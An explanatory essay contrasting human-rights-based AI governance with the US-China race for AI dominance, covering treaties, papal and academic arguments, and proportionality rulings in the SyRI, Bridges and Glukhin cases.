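# Human-rights-based AI governance as an alternative to a race for technical dominance

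## The AI race and the basics of human-rights law

Human-rights-based AI governance is the position that human-rights law should set the rules for how governments and companies build and use artificial intelligence. Human-rights law consists of the treaties, constitutional provisions and court decisions that require states to respect and protect every person's rights. Supporters of this position usually offer it as an alternative to treating AI as a contest that one country or company will win.

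An AI race is a competition between states or firms in which each speeds up, or accepts less safety and protection, because it fears that a rival will lead. A race in this sense requires competitive pressure as well as a desire to be first. Competitive pressure is what a state or firm expects to lose if it holds back while its rivals do not.

### The race for technical dominance

The bluntest official statement of the race is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the Trump administration presented in July 2025 at an event titled "Winning the AI Race". In the plan's epigraph, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In the introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio compare the contest to the space race and argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards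 and gain the economic and military benefits. They mention competitors but name none. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, took the rival to be China, and the later chapters support her reading, since they propose measures against Chinese influence in international bodies and tighter controls on chip exports.

Much of the plan concerns building data centres, power lines and chip factories, but its deregulatory measures matter more for rights. The White House proposed to steer AI-related federal funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, to reopen consumer-protection cases that "unduly burden AI innovation", and to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's standard framework for managing AI risk. In these passages, the White House treats protection mainly as a burden. But the plan also addresses safety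 by backing research into how AI models work internally, tests of whether leading models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, and preparation for AI incidents.

Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Karen Kornbluh of the German Marshall Fund, writing in the Gulf Times, objected that the plan did not mention human rights. The phrase indeed appears nowhere in the text. The closest passage, on scientific datasets, calls for respect for individual rights, civil liberties, privacy and confidentiality. The plan also has a section on free speech, which is a human right under the main treaties, but its measures deal with ideological bias in chatbots the government buys and censorship in Chinese models. The more significant omission is that the plan never recommends assessing how an AI system will affect people's rights before it is used.

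Chinese official documents fit the race framing less easily. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents, which are to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It describes AI as an international public good and backs the United Nations as the main channel for governing it. CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance*, from an international alliance of civil society groups, is more critical of that multilateralism, describing it as a state-led model with no role for civil society.

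China's plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026, has a more combative tone. Its opening chapters, as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, describe rivalry between major countries as more intense than ever and aim to gain the initiative in "fierce international competition". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to support the country's bid for global leadership in AI and other technologies. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that this is the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

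On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed China's own export controls, which would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft, as described in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defence or critical information infrastructure. Exports could also be restricted for models with two trillion or more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than two trillion parameters.

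According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export controls would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Exporters had to register certain transfers immediately, while public consultation ran until 15 November. The commerce ministry said the controls were meant to protect security, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Washington also cited national security in June 2026 when it asked the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted. Such controls can both hold back a rival and limit misuse, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell how much of the motive is the race.

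Companies also compete on their own account. AsiaOne reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were in the lead, partly because of American chip controls, and that Chinese developers were narrowing the gap. In a small, clear example of the race, the same report said that Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how much AI could speed up cyberattacks, which worried Beijing, and that Chinese companies had begun developing their own versions.

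Some leaders of the top AI laboratories say openly that the pace of development is a problem. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within the week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging companies to keep developing AI but to take the time to put adequate safeguards in place. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026) reported that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. Agreeing was easy, since it did not commit any of them to slowing down.

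Most countries have no laboratory competing in the AI race. The diplomat Rein Tammsaar told UN News (2026) that the concentration of frontier developers in the United States and China left other countries "with a lot of questions", and that developing countries feared being left behind. Although they are rivals, the United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

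### What human-rights law requires, and of whom

Modern human-rights law begins with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948. Its thirty articles start from the equal dignity of all human beings. They cover life, liberty, privacy and free expression, as well as work, education and a share in the benefits of science. The Declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, so it does not bind states by itself. But some of its content, including the bans on torture and slavery, binds every state as customary international law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as legally required.

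Two treaties adopted in 1966 made most of the Declaration legally binding on the states that join them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as life, fair trial, privacy and expression, which states must respect and ensure from the time they join. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and an adequate standard of living, and requires states to work towards fully realising these rights as far as their resources allow.

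Europe has two further instruments. The European Convention on Human Rights (1950) is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a body of 46 states separate from the European Union. The EU has its own Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009. The rights the EU calls "fundamental" largely overlap with international human rights, though the Charter adds some, including a separate right to the protection of personal data.

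| Instrument | Whom it binds | United States and China | Where a person can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration (1948) | No state as a treaty; parts of it bind all states as custom | No treaty duties for either | No dedicated body |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | States that have ratified it | US ratified in 1992; China signed in 1998 but has not ratified | Human Rights Committee, if the state accepts complaints |
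| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) | States that have ratified it | China ratified in 2001; US signed in 1977 but has not ratified | Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, if the state accepts complaints |
| European Convention (1950) | The 46 states of the Council of Europe | Neither is a party | European Court of Human Rights, after the national courts |
| EU Charter (binding since 2009) | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law | Binds neither | National courts, which can refer questions to the EU Court of Justice |

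Individuals hold these rights and states owe the duties. The treaties cover people within a state's jurisdiction, whether or not they are citizens, so a migrant at a border post has rights against the officials who run a face-recognition system there. Companies are not parties to the treaties, but under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should respect human rights. Givens and Kornbluh write in the Gulf Times that the Principles "require" this, which overstates the legal position, because the Principles are not a treaty and bind a company only where a national law or a contract incorporates them.

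Lawyers commonly sort what a state owes into duties to respect, protect and fulfil rights. To respect a right, the state must not violate it, for example by having police track peaceful protesters with facial recognition without any legal basis. To protect a right, the state must act against harm by others, for example by prohibiting an employer's hiring software from screening out women. To fulfil a right, the state needs money and institutions, such as a court or regulator that can hear a rejected applicant's complaint. The duty to protect connects human-rights law to private AI developers. It is a positive obligation, so a government can breach it by doing nothing. In June 2026 the UN human rights office published a study of how all these duties apply over the full lifecycle of an AI system. *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, from the University of Padova Human Rights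 Centre, summarises the study.

Rights also differ in how far a state may limit them. Nothing justifies violating an absolute right, such as freedom from torture or slavery, not even an emergency, a war or a rival's lead in AI. Most of the rights that everyday AI systems affect, such as privacy, expression and assembly, are qualified. A state may interfere with them if it acts under a law, pursues a recognised aim and goes no further than necessary.

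No treaty lists technological dominance as a recognised aim for interfering with a qualified right, but treaties repeatedly list national security, which both Washington and Beijing use to defend their policies. The European Convention also allows interference with private life for a country's "economic well-being", an aim its article on free expression omits. A government in a race can therefore cite a recognised aim when it interferes with a qualified right. It must still show that the particular interference was necessary, and a general appeal to competition does not show that.

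Enforcement is uneven, and weakest at the international level, where the race takes place. National courts do most of the enforcing. In Europe, a person who has lost in the national courts can go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments bind the state concerned. The UN committees review states' reports and, where a state allows it, hear individual complaints, but their findings are not binding in the same way. Neither the United States nor China accepts such complaints under either Covenant. American courts also do not apply the civil and political Covenant directly, because the United States declared when ratifying it that its main provisions are not self-executing, meaning that judges cannot apply them without further legislation. The US Constitution protects speech and forbids unreasonable searches, and American courts have more power to enforce it than any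 UN committee has, but it mostly restrains the government, not private companies.

### The dispute over which comes first

In 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, argued repeatedly that rights should govern AI. At a summit in India in February, he presented human rights as a framework for the safe design, development and use of AI, Sharma (2026) reports in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*. By September, he had warned that AI could pose an existential risk to humanity and called for independent checks and agreed limits, according to Katanich (2026) in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*.

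In an open letter of 14 September, Türk wrote that the "current race towards ever more powerful AI" was raising such risks, and that the United States and China had to align their approaches so that competition between them did not encourage "a race to the bottom". He wanted the states that host leading AI companies to verify what the companies' models can do, and to require the companies to report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for their effects on people's rights. He welcomed Amodei's essay but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient".

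Global Issues reported that Türk answered the complaint that safeguards slow innovation by saying nobody should have to give up their rights for the sake of progress. This is a moral reply to an economic claim, and a safeguard might well slow innovation and still be something people are owed. The letter also depends on the cooperation of two governments. Türk's office can investigate, publish and persuade, but he has no power to command them.

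In November he spoke to a meeting in Geneva about who holds power over AI. He said that five companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and he called this way of governing the technology "almost mediaeval". Referring to discussions of the odds that AI will bring down civilisation, he asked, "who decides what chances we take?" *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (Kitson, 2026) reported the speech.

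Others reach similar conclusions through different arguments. Among civil society groups, CIVICUS Lens calls for strong regulation "with human rights at its heart". The Elders, a group of former leaders, published a declaration that describes AI as a shared global challenge and rejects the idea that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. In 2019, the legal scholars Lorna McGregor, Daragh Murray and Vivian Ng proposed international human-rights law as the framework for holding the makers and users of algorithms accountable. Pope Leo XIV has made an argument based on human dignity in an encyclical.

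The White House, by contrast, holds that America must win the AI race and that onerous regulation stands in the way. Business leaders applauded its plan. In reactions collected by the American Presidency Project, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, praised the plan's "clear" mission to win the race. OpenAI's Sam Altman has made the case in language closer to that of his critics, saying the aim is to make sure that "democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI".

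The argument for a rights-based approach rests on three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that rights should anchor AI governance, so that whoever builds or uses a system starts from what people are legally owed and must justify any interference with it. The second is that this differs from risk-based regulation, in which duties grow with the estimated probability and severity of harm. The third, and most ambitious, is that rights rules can restrain competition between states and between firms. But a court might rightly ban a city's face-recognition cameras without slowing any laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

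## Why human dignity and rights should anchor AI governance

The argument for starting from rights has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every person has a worth that does not depend on how useful, talented or productive they are.
2. Human rights give this worth a legal form, by turning it into particular things that states owe people.
3. Most states have already accepted these rights, by joining treaties.
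4. AI systems affect what the rights protect, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing.
5. People should therefore judge AI by whether its makers and users respect rights, and not by who has the technical lead.

AI's effects on rights are easy to show. Kate Jones (2023), in *AI governance and human rights*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, gave the examples of sentencing tools that may discriminate against minorities, software that may make unfair decisions about welfare or migration, and systems that infer sensitive information about people. Most states have also joined the main human rights treaties, but this supports anchoring AI governance in rights less than it seems to. Joining a treaty shows that a state took on a duty, but not that the duty is morally sound or that the state will honour it.

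Under this conclusion, a technical lead can still be valuable, but as a means that somebody has to justify by what it does for people. Sam Altman partly accepts this when he says that democratic AI should win over authoritarian AI, because he defends the lead by appealing to people's freedom. On the rights view, he would also have to show that the companies and governments in the race respect people's freedom as they compete.

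However, the premises do not show that people should judge AI by rights rather than by another standard. For years, companies and governments mostly chose voluntary ethics principles instead.

### What rights add to ethics principles

Jones reports that an online inventory listed more than 165 sets of AI ethics guidelines by 2022, and that many such documents never mention human rights. In a 2020 review she cites, 23 of 36 prominent sets referred to international human rights, and only five used them as a framework. She says this is partly because software developers rarely involve human-rights specialists in their discussions. At a large 2022 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, three of more than 180 accepted papers mentioned human rights in their abstracts.

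Her main complaint is that companies can interpret ethics principles however they like. Ethics is a branch of philosophy with many competing versions. Terms such as "transparency" mean different things in different documents, and others, such as "beneficence", are too general to apply. She quotes Philip Alston, a former UN expert on extreme poverty: "as long as you are focused on ethics, it's mine against yours".

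Human-rights law has more specific content. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, lists the only grounds on which a state may restrict peaceful assembly, including national security, public order and the rights of others. Police who want to scan a protest with facial recognition have to justify it on one of those grounds. In *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, Anna Su similarly argues that human-rights law can supply authoritative definitions of contested terms such as fairness and equality. But the limits of some rights are still unclear. Jones admits this is true even of freedom of thought, an absolute right, because hardly anyone tested its limits before technology companies began to influence people on a large scale.

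Human rights also have an authority that no company's charter can match. Every state has joined at least some of the core treaties, and every UN member takes part in the Universal Periodic Review, in which other states examine its human rights record. Jones adds a practical reason to rely on these norms, since rival governments are unlikely to agree on new ones. This is persuasive, although governments agree more on the texts than on what the texts mean for AI.

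A company that writes its own ethics principles also decides how much harm is acceptable. In 2022 Google's principles allowed it to go ahead despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Jones contrasts this with human rights due diligence, which requires a company to reduce the risk to people's rights rather than simply weigh it against benefits elsewhere. The contrast is limited because due diligence is often voluntary too.

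Rights differ from ethical principles most in their remedies, because courts do not award compensation for a breach of ethics. In Houston, a school district used a private company's algorithm to rate teachers and dismiss those who scored badly. In 2017 a federal court let the teachers' challenge proceed because they had no meaningful way to check their scores, and the district settled and abandoned the algorithm. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled that a lender had discriminated against a man by refusing him credit based on statistics about other people's gender, first language, age and neighbourhood. The tribunal prohibited the method.

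Neither case depended on whether the school district or the lender had adopted any principles. But the Houston teachers relied on the US Constitution, not a treaty, and could do so because their employer was a public body. Rights claims can also fail, as in 2016, when Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence.

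According to CircleID's *What would a human rights based approach to AI governance look like* (2023), ethics can still complement human rights but is harmful as a substitute, because replacing them may suggest that existing law is unsuitable or inadequate. Jones, who agrees that the two belong together, calls rights necessary but not sufficient because the law develops more slowly than technology. She wants rights to be a baseline to which companies can add stricter commitments.

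### The dignity argument in *Magnifica Humanitas*

A treaty can establish what a state owes people without settling why. Pope Leo XIV gives an answer in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) about protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to industrial capitalism (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

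Leo starts from the claim that people's value does not depend on what they achieve or produce. In a passage quoted by Mathias Risse, a philosopher of human rights at Harvard, he says that some rights therefore belong to everyone "simply by virtue of being human". Leo thinks AI is strengthening the opposite view. Following Pope Francis, he calls this view the "technocratic paradigm", in which efficiency, control and profit alone shape personal, social and economic decisions. If a person's worth depended on usefulness, a machine that did their job better would make them worth less.

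The political theorist Viktor Poletko points out in *Disarming AI* that Pope Leo takes a favourable view of AI overall and welcomes machines that take over arduous or dangerous work. But Leo denies that AI is a neutral tool, good or bad only according to its use, because designers have already built some idea of the person and of society into its data and models. He therefore wants the public to examine AI's design as well as its purpose, and he wants particular people to answer for what the systems do.

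The same concern explains Leo's doubts about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. He does not reject it, but he says people must be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and hold them to shared standards of social justice. A more moral AI, he writes, "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few". A laboratory could fully align a model with values its staff had chosen without giving the people who live with the model any say. Human rights offer public standards for discussing these frameworks, although they too began with relatively few people, because governments negotiated them.

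Leo also wants to "disarm" AI. Poletko takes this to mean that governments should regulate AI, that it should no longer follow the logic of armed competition, and that designers should pay more attention to the values they convey. The word covers both weapons, where Leo asks for effective human control over lethal decisions, and the AI race. In a race, the people AI affects easily become a means of getting ahead, as workers, users or sources of data. A moral appeal can explain what is wrong with that, but it does not give a government a way to stop while its rivals carry on.

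A reader who does not share Leo's faith can accept most of this. His argument relies on theology mainly to explain why people have worth, which in Catholic teaching is because God created them in his own image. The best-known secular explanation is Kant's, that people can set their own ends and so nobody may treat them merely as means, though philosophers have to stretch this to cover infants. A more modest argument is that any test of usefulness would exclude infants and the severely ill, and hardly anyone is willing to exclude them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights avoids the choice by leaving out God, so that states with different beliefs could accept the same list of rights.

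Risse, who argues from secular premises, finds that Leo's most searching points overlap with his own earlier work, and he thinks this convergence "ought to carry weight". It shows that the conclusions can be reached without the theology. It is weaker evidence that they are true, because Catholic thinkers helped shape modern ideas of human rights, so the two traditions are not fully independent.

Risse also thinks Leo stops short. He asks which institutions, with what powers, could combine the reach to govern, technological power and a commitment to rights, all of which he considers necessary. He regrets that Leo does not name China, whose export of surveillance technology he regards as one of the most serious threats to rights. For concrete proposals he turns to Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, who wants to make the heads of social media platforms personally liable for harm. Poletko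 replies in effect that this is asking too much, since encyclicals are "moral compasses rather than policy papers". That is a fair description of most encyclicals, but a pope can back a particular institution, since Leo XIII, as Risse notes, endorsed trade unions in 1891.

### Too Western, individualistic, narrow or abstract?

In a 2020 paper, Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, answered four common objections to basing AI governance on human rights. The Living Library's *Beyond a Human Rights-based approach to AI Governance* includes her abstract, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) covers her replies.

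Critics say human rights are **too Western** and impose one culture's values on everyone else, as empires once did. Smuha replies that countries from across the world agreed to the Universal Declaration through diplomacy, and that violations do not show that rights shouldn't be universal. The 1948 vote is not very strong evidence of global agreement, because only 48 states voted for the Declaration, eight abstained, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. The later human rights Covenants are better evidence, since most former colonies joined them after independence and each now has more than 170 parties.

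In *Critically Embracing Human Rights Frameworks in AI*, Catriona Gray replies differently, drawing on scholars who argue that the history of human rights is not only European, because colonised peoples also developed the idea in struggles to have their humanity recognised. She distrusts Smuha's search for consensus and sees rights as a tool for contesting power, including the power of the experts who usually speak for human rights. Her view fits the history better than an account of rights as an agreement among diplomats, but it gives up some of the settled authority that attracts Jones to rights.

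The charge of Western imposition therefore fails as a claim about the law, but it is stronger as a claim about practice. Jones cites a review of every national AI strategy published by the start of 2020, which found that only European countries and India referred to human rights. Many East and South-East Asian governments had strategies that did not. Human-rights law leaves governments some discretion over how they carry out most rights, so countries that accept the same treaty need not adopt the same rules for AI.

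Some critics object that rights are **too individualistic** because they protect each person at the expense of society. Smuha (2020) replied that society gains when its members are free, healthy and well educated, and that most rights already allow for the interests of others. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) nonetheless made a strong case against relying on individual rights, arguing that AI can cause "societal harm", meaning damage to a shared interest that goes beyond the sum of the harms to individuals. For example, if a campaign uses personal data to manipulate voters, the election result affects even people it never targeted.

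She gave three reasons why individuals will not prevent such harm by going to court. Often they do not know that an AI system has affected them, or cannot prove it. Even if they know, their loss may be too small to justify the cost of a case. And they may have agreed to the practice for some personal benefit, leaving everyone else unprotected. She drew her remedy from environmental law, which faces the same difficulty with pollution. She proposed compulsory impact assessments with public comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information and to sue without proving personal harm.

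This answer is better than her first, and it concedes much of the objection. Her later proposals still include rights, but ones that a citizen could use on behalf of the public. Jones reaches a similar view by considering remedies. She writes that individual complaint systems deal better with serious harm to a few people than with harm to many, so groups must be able to challenge a whole AI system and not just a single decision.

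Some critics call rights too narrow because they bind the state and not the companies that build most AI. Smuha answers that states increasingly enforce rights between private parties, as part of their duty to protect people. The Finnish lender is an example. This answers the objection only where a legislature has passed a law to do this and a court or regulator applies it. Some harms may also fall outside existing rights altogether, and catastrophic risk is the most disputed case.

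The remaining objection is that rights are too abstract to guide an engineer. Smuha regards this as partly a strength, because a general principle can cover a technology that nobody foresaw, and courts and legislatures turn principles into detailed rules over time. The philosopher Cansu Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, finds the problem most serious when rights conflict. For example, developers of a diagnostic system need patients' data. Better diagnosis serves the right to life, but collecting the data limits the right to privacy. If developers cannot fully respect both, Canca argues, the Universal Declaration gives them no way to proceed, whereas moral theory does, such as the utilitarian aim of reducing overall harm.

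Jones answers that human-rights courts routinely weigh rights against each other and against the interests of society. Her answer works, largely because Canca criticizes only the Declaration, which has no court. The treaties and decades of judgments built on it contain the method Canca misses. But a judge who weighs privacy against better diagnosis is still making a moral judgment, and another judge might weigh them differently. Human-rights law determines who must decide and requires them to give reasons, but it doesn't guarantee one right answer.

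Smuha answered the critics, but she also warned, in the abstract that The Living Library reproduces, that a rights-based framework could fall short of its purpose unless governments clarified how rights apply to AI, wrote more concrete rules where needed, strengthened enforcement and secured the social conditions that make rights possible.

### Vague dignity and concentrated ownership

Dignity is criticized as vague even more than rights are. Suppose a care home gives a lonely resident a companion robot. One relative might say that leaving her with a machine insults her dignity, while another might say the robot preserves it by making her less dependent on busy staff. They can't settle their disagreement by appealing to dignity alone. Leo's call in his letter to regulate "intrusive" technologies has a similar difficulty because, as Poletko notes, the term can be read broadly or narrowly.

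Dignity can explain why people have rights, while more specific rights decide individual cases. For example, a care-home resident has a right to privacy if a robot records her and a right to health if it replaces care she needs. This approach works as long as dignity serves only as the basis for those rights, but it fails when a lawmaker or judge uses dignity as the whole test. That can happen in the EU, where Article 1 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects dignity in its own right.

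The objection about ownership is harder to answer. A rights claim can stop a company from misusing someone's data without changing who owns the data, the models or the computers. Volker Türk complained that a few companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, but he could not point to a right that this concentration in itself violates. Gray says a coming test for human rights is whether they can help dismantle such concentrations of power and the extraction of labour and raw materials behind AI, or only regulate the products.

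Leo goes further than human-rights law by drawing on the Catholic teaching that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone and that private property is subordinate to that purpose. He extends this principle to patents, algorithms, platforms, infrastructure and data, and wants people to find ways of managing data as a common good. Risse reaches much the same position without the theology. He argues that many people contribute to producing data and its uses have public consequences, yet American law treats it as a private commodity.

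Neither of them shows how common ownership of data would work. Poletko mentions Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how some communities manage shared resources without heavy regulation or predatory privatisation, but he doubts that anyone knows how to apply her findings to data. He adds that the companies that profit from data have little reason to give it up.

Economic and social rights offer the most promising legal basis for a reply. Jones thinks governments can use them to consider how society should distribute AI's benefits, and the Universal Declaration includes a right to share in the benefits of science. But the Declaration also protects the right to property, which data centre owners can cite. And the United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has not ratified the Covenant on economic and social rights.

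## How courts test an AI system against human rights

Under human-rights law, courts use an established test, called proportionality, to decide whether a government may use a particular AI system on people. The person complaining must first show that the system interferes with a right. The government must then justify the interference, so it can lose if it fails to explain how the system works.

### The seven questions

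In its fullest form, the test goes through seven questions:

1. Does the system interfere with a right? The threshold is low. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, officials interfere with private life merely by storing data about it, even if they never use the data.
2. Does clear law allow the interference? People must be able to find the law and foresee roughly how officials will apply it, and it must contain safeguards against arbitrary decisions. It need not be a statute, since a published police policy can count.
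3. Does the interference serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime? Governments seldom fail here.
4. Is it necessary? The system has to be capable of serving the aim, and there must be no milder measure that would serve it well enough.
5. Is the cost to people proportionate to the benefit?
6. Does the essence of the right survive? In 2015 the EU Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's messages fails here.
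7. Does the person have an effective remedy?

Courts group these questions differently. The Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), used the British version, under which a court decides whether the objective is important enough to limit a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to it, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the result strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. The European Court of Human Rights usually asks whether an interference was "necessary in a democratic society", which covers both necessity and proportionality, and it leaves national authorities some latitude in deciding this. Only the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly requires that limits on a right respect its essence.

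If a court finds the law too vague, the government can write a clearer one and resume using the AI system, but a clearer law won't make the use lawful if the court finds the use itself unnecessary.

When a right is absolute, the court does not ask whether the state had a legitimate aim or struck a fair balance. The state loses once the court finds that officials tortured someone or sent a person to a country where they faced a real risk of torture. In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), the Strasbourg court refused to weigh that risk against the danger a suspected terrorist posed to the public. A government that used software to decide which asylum seekers to deport could not defend a deportation by pointing to the software's overall accuracy. The parties would instead argue about whether the risk was real and the treatment severe enough. The leading AI cases so far concern privacy and expression, which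 are qualified rights, so the judges had to apply more of the test.

### SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes, or breaking labour law. Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax administration, asked the social affairs minister to run it. A government data agency replaced names with codes and linked the bodies' files. A risk model then assigned points for suspicious signs, and anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential hit. Inspectorate staff checked for false positives, and the minister issued a "risk report" on those who remained, meaning they were worth investigating.

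The government published only a few examples of the signs. One was a bank balance that had grown exponentially in a year. Another was a person with several lock-up garages who had registered a number of vehicles in a short time.

In March 2018 a group of civil society organisations and two writers sued the state. A trade union federation joined them, and Philip Alston, then a UN expert, supported their case. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled in February 2020.

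Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life but disagreed about how seriously. The claimants described a dragnet that used deep learning, in which software finds its own patterns in large amounts of data. The government described a simple decision tree that compared existing files. The judges could not check which description was right, because the government had kept the model secret so that people would not adapt their behaviour to it. They accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, though the law allowed it. They also found that a risk report had a significant effect on a person even if no investigation followed, since officials could keep it for two years and share it with police and prosecutors.

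One test is whether an AI system has a clear basis in law. The Dutch parliament had given SyRI a statutory basis from 2014, but the court declined to decide whether the statute was clear enough because it thought the safeguards were inadequate in any case.

**Legitimate aim.** Nobody disputed that SyRI served the country's economic well-being.

The government also won on necessity. It put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest the figures. They proposed checking applications more strictly at the start as a milder measure, but the judges saw too little evidence that this would be enough. The claimants also said that SyRI projects had produced no results. The court replied that the government did not have to establish beforehand that the system worked. This was generous, because it is hard to weigh a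 system's benefits against its harms without knowing whether it works.

SyRI failed the **proportionality** test for two main reasons. First, nobody outside the government could verify it. The legislation did not explain which facts pointed to a higher risk, how the model worked or how officials had validated it, and the subject of a risk report had no practical way to contest it. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the system would make links based on bias, for example against poorer people or immigrants, and could not tell whether officials had dealt with that risk.

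Second, the legislation allowed agencies to use too much data without enough scrutiny. The 17 permitted categories included work, tax, property and housing, and the judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not process. Each agency decided for itself whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a whole project in advance.

The court made no separate finding on whether SyRI respected the essence of the right to private life, because it was applying the Convention and not the Charter. It did cite the Strasbourg court's view that human dignity and freedom are the Convention's very essence, but only to help define private life.

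The judges did not examine the Convention's articles on fair trial and effective remedy because they had already found a violation. They ruled that the provisions on SyRI were not binding on the winning organisations and the people they represented. They refused to order the government to delete all the data it had collected or to hand over its risk models, which the claimants could seek through another court procedure.

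Privacy First, one of the winning organisations, reports that the government did not appeal and that Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019. The judges said that risk profiles do not in themselves violate the Convention, and they left in place the general law under which agencies share data to fight fraud. Privacy First therefore goes too far when it writes that the court told the government to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis.

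The court found that the government had not shown that SyRI was safe to use on people, and it held the government's secrecy against it. It never found that SyRI had flagged the wrong people or discriminated against anyone. Placing the burden of proof on the government is the method's greatest strength, because someone facing a secret system can rarely prove that it is biased. But this approach also limited the victory, because the judges objected to the legislation "in its current form" and said that other legal safeguards might have made up for keeping the model secret.

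### Facial recognition in Cardiff and Moscow

The *Bridges* case began with a pilot by South Wales Police, which used live facial recognition about 50 times at public events between 2017 and 2019. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist of several hundred people. The Court of Appeal estimated that the cameras scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice, once in a Cardiff shopping street and once at a defence exhibition. He was not on a watchlist, and the software would have deleted his image almost at once.

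The police lost because their rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could set up the cameras. One category, people "where intelligence is required", could have covered anyone who interested the police. The force had also breached Britain's statutory equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it, but the judges answered that people also make mistakes in identifying faces.

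The police won on proportionality, however. The two deployments had helped them make two arrests and spot a man who had made a bomb threat at the same exhibition a year earlier, while the effect on Bridges was negligible. His lawyers argued that the court should weigh the effect on everybody the cameras had scanned. The judges refused, holding that a slight impact "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected".

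That reasoning is convincing for one man on two days, but much less so for a system designed to scan everyone. It also leaves out what Smuha calls societal harm. Bridges had complained only about what the police did to him, and the judges suggested that a court might count everyone affected if somebody challenged a general policy.

The court formally declared that the police had acted unlawfully on the points they lost. The force did not appeal and later resumed using live facial recognition under revised rules.

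In Moscow the problem was what the police used the technology for. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on the messaging service Telegram, identified him within two days and arrested him at a station a week after his protest. A court fined him about €283 for failing to give notice of a demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure.

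In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police had used facial recognition to find Glukhin, a protester. He could not prove it because Russian law did not require police to record its use, but the government did not deny it and offered no other explanation for how they had found him so quickly. The judges had "strong doubts" that Russian law was clear enough, since it let police process biometric data in connection with any court proceedings, however minor the offence. But they decided the case on necessity, finding no pressing social need for such an intrusive search because Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody. They said live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification.

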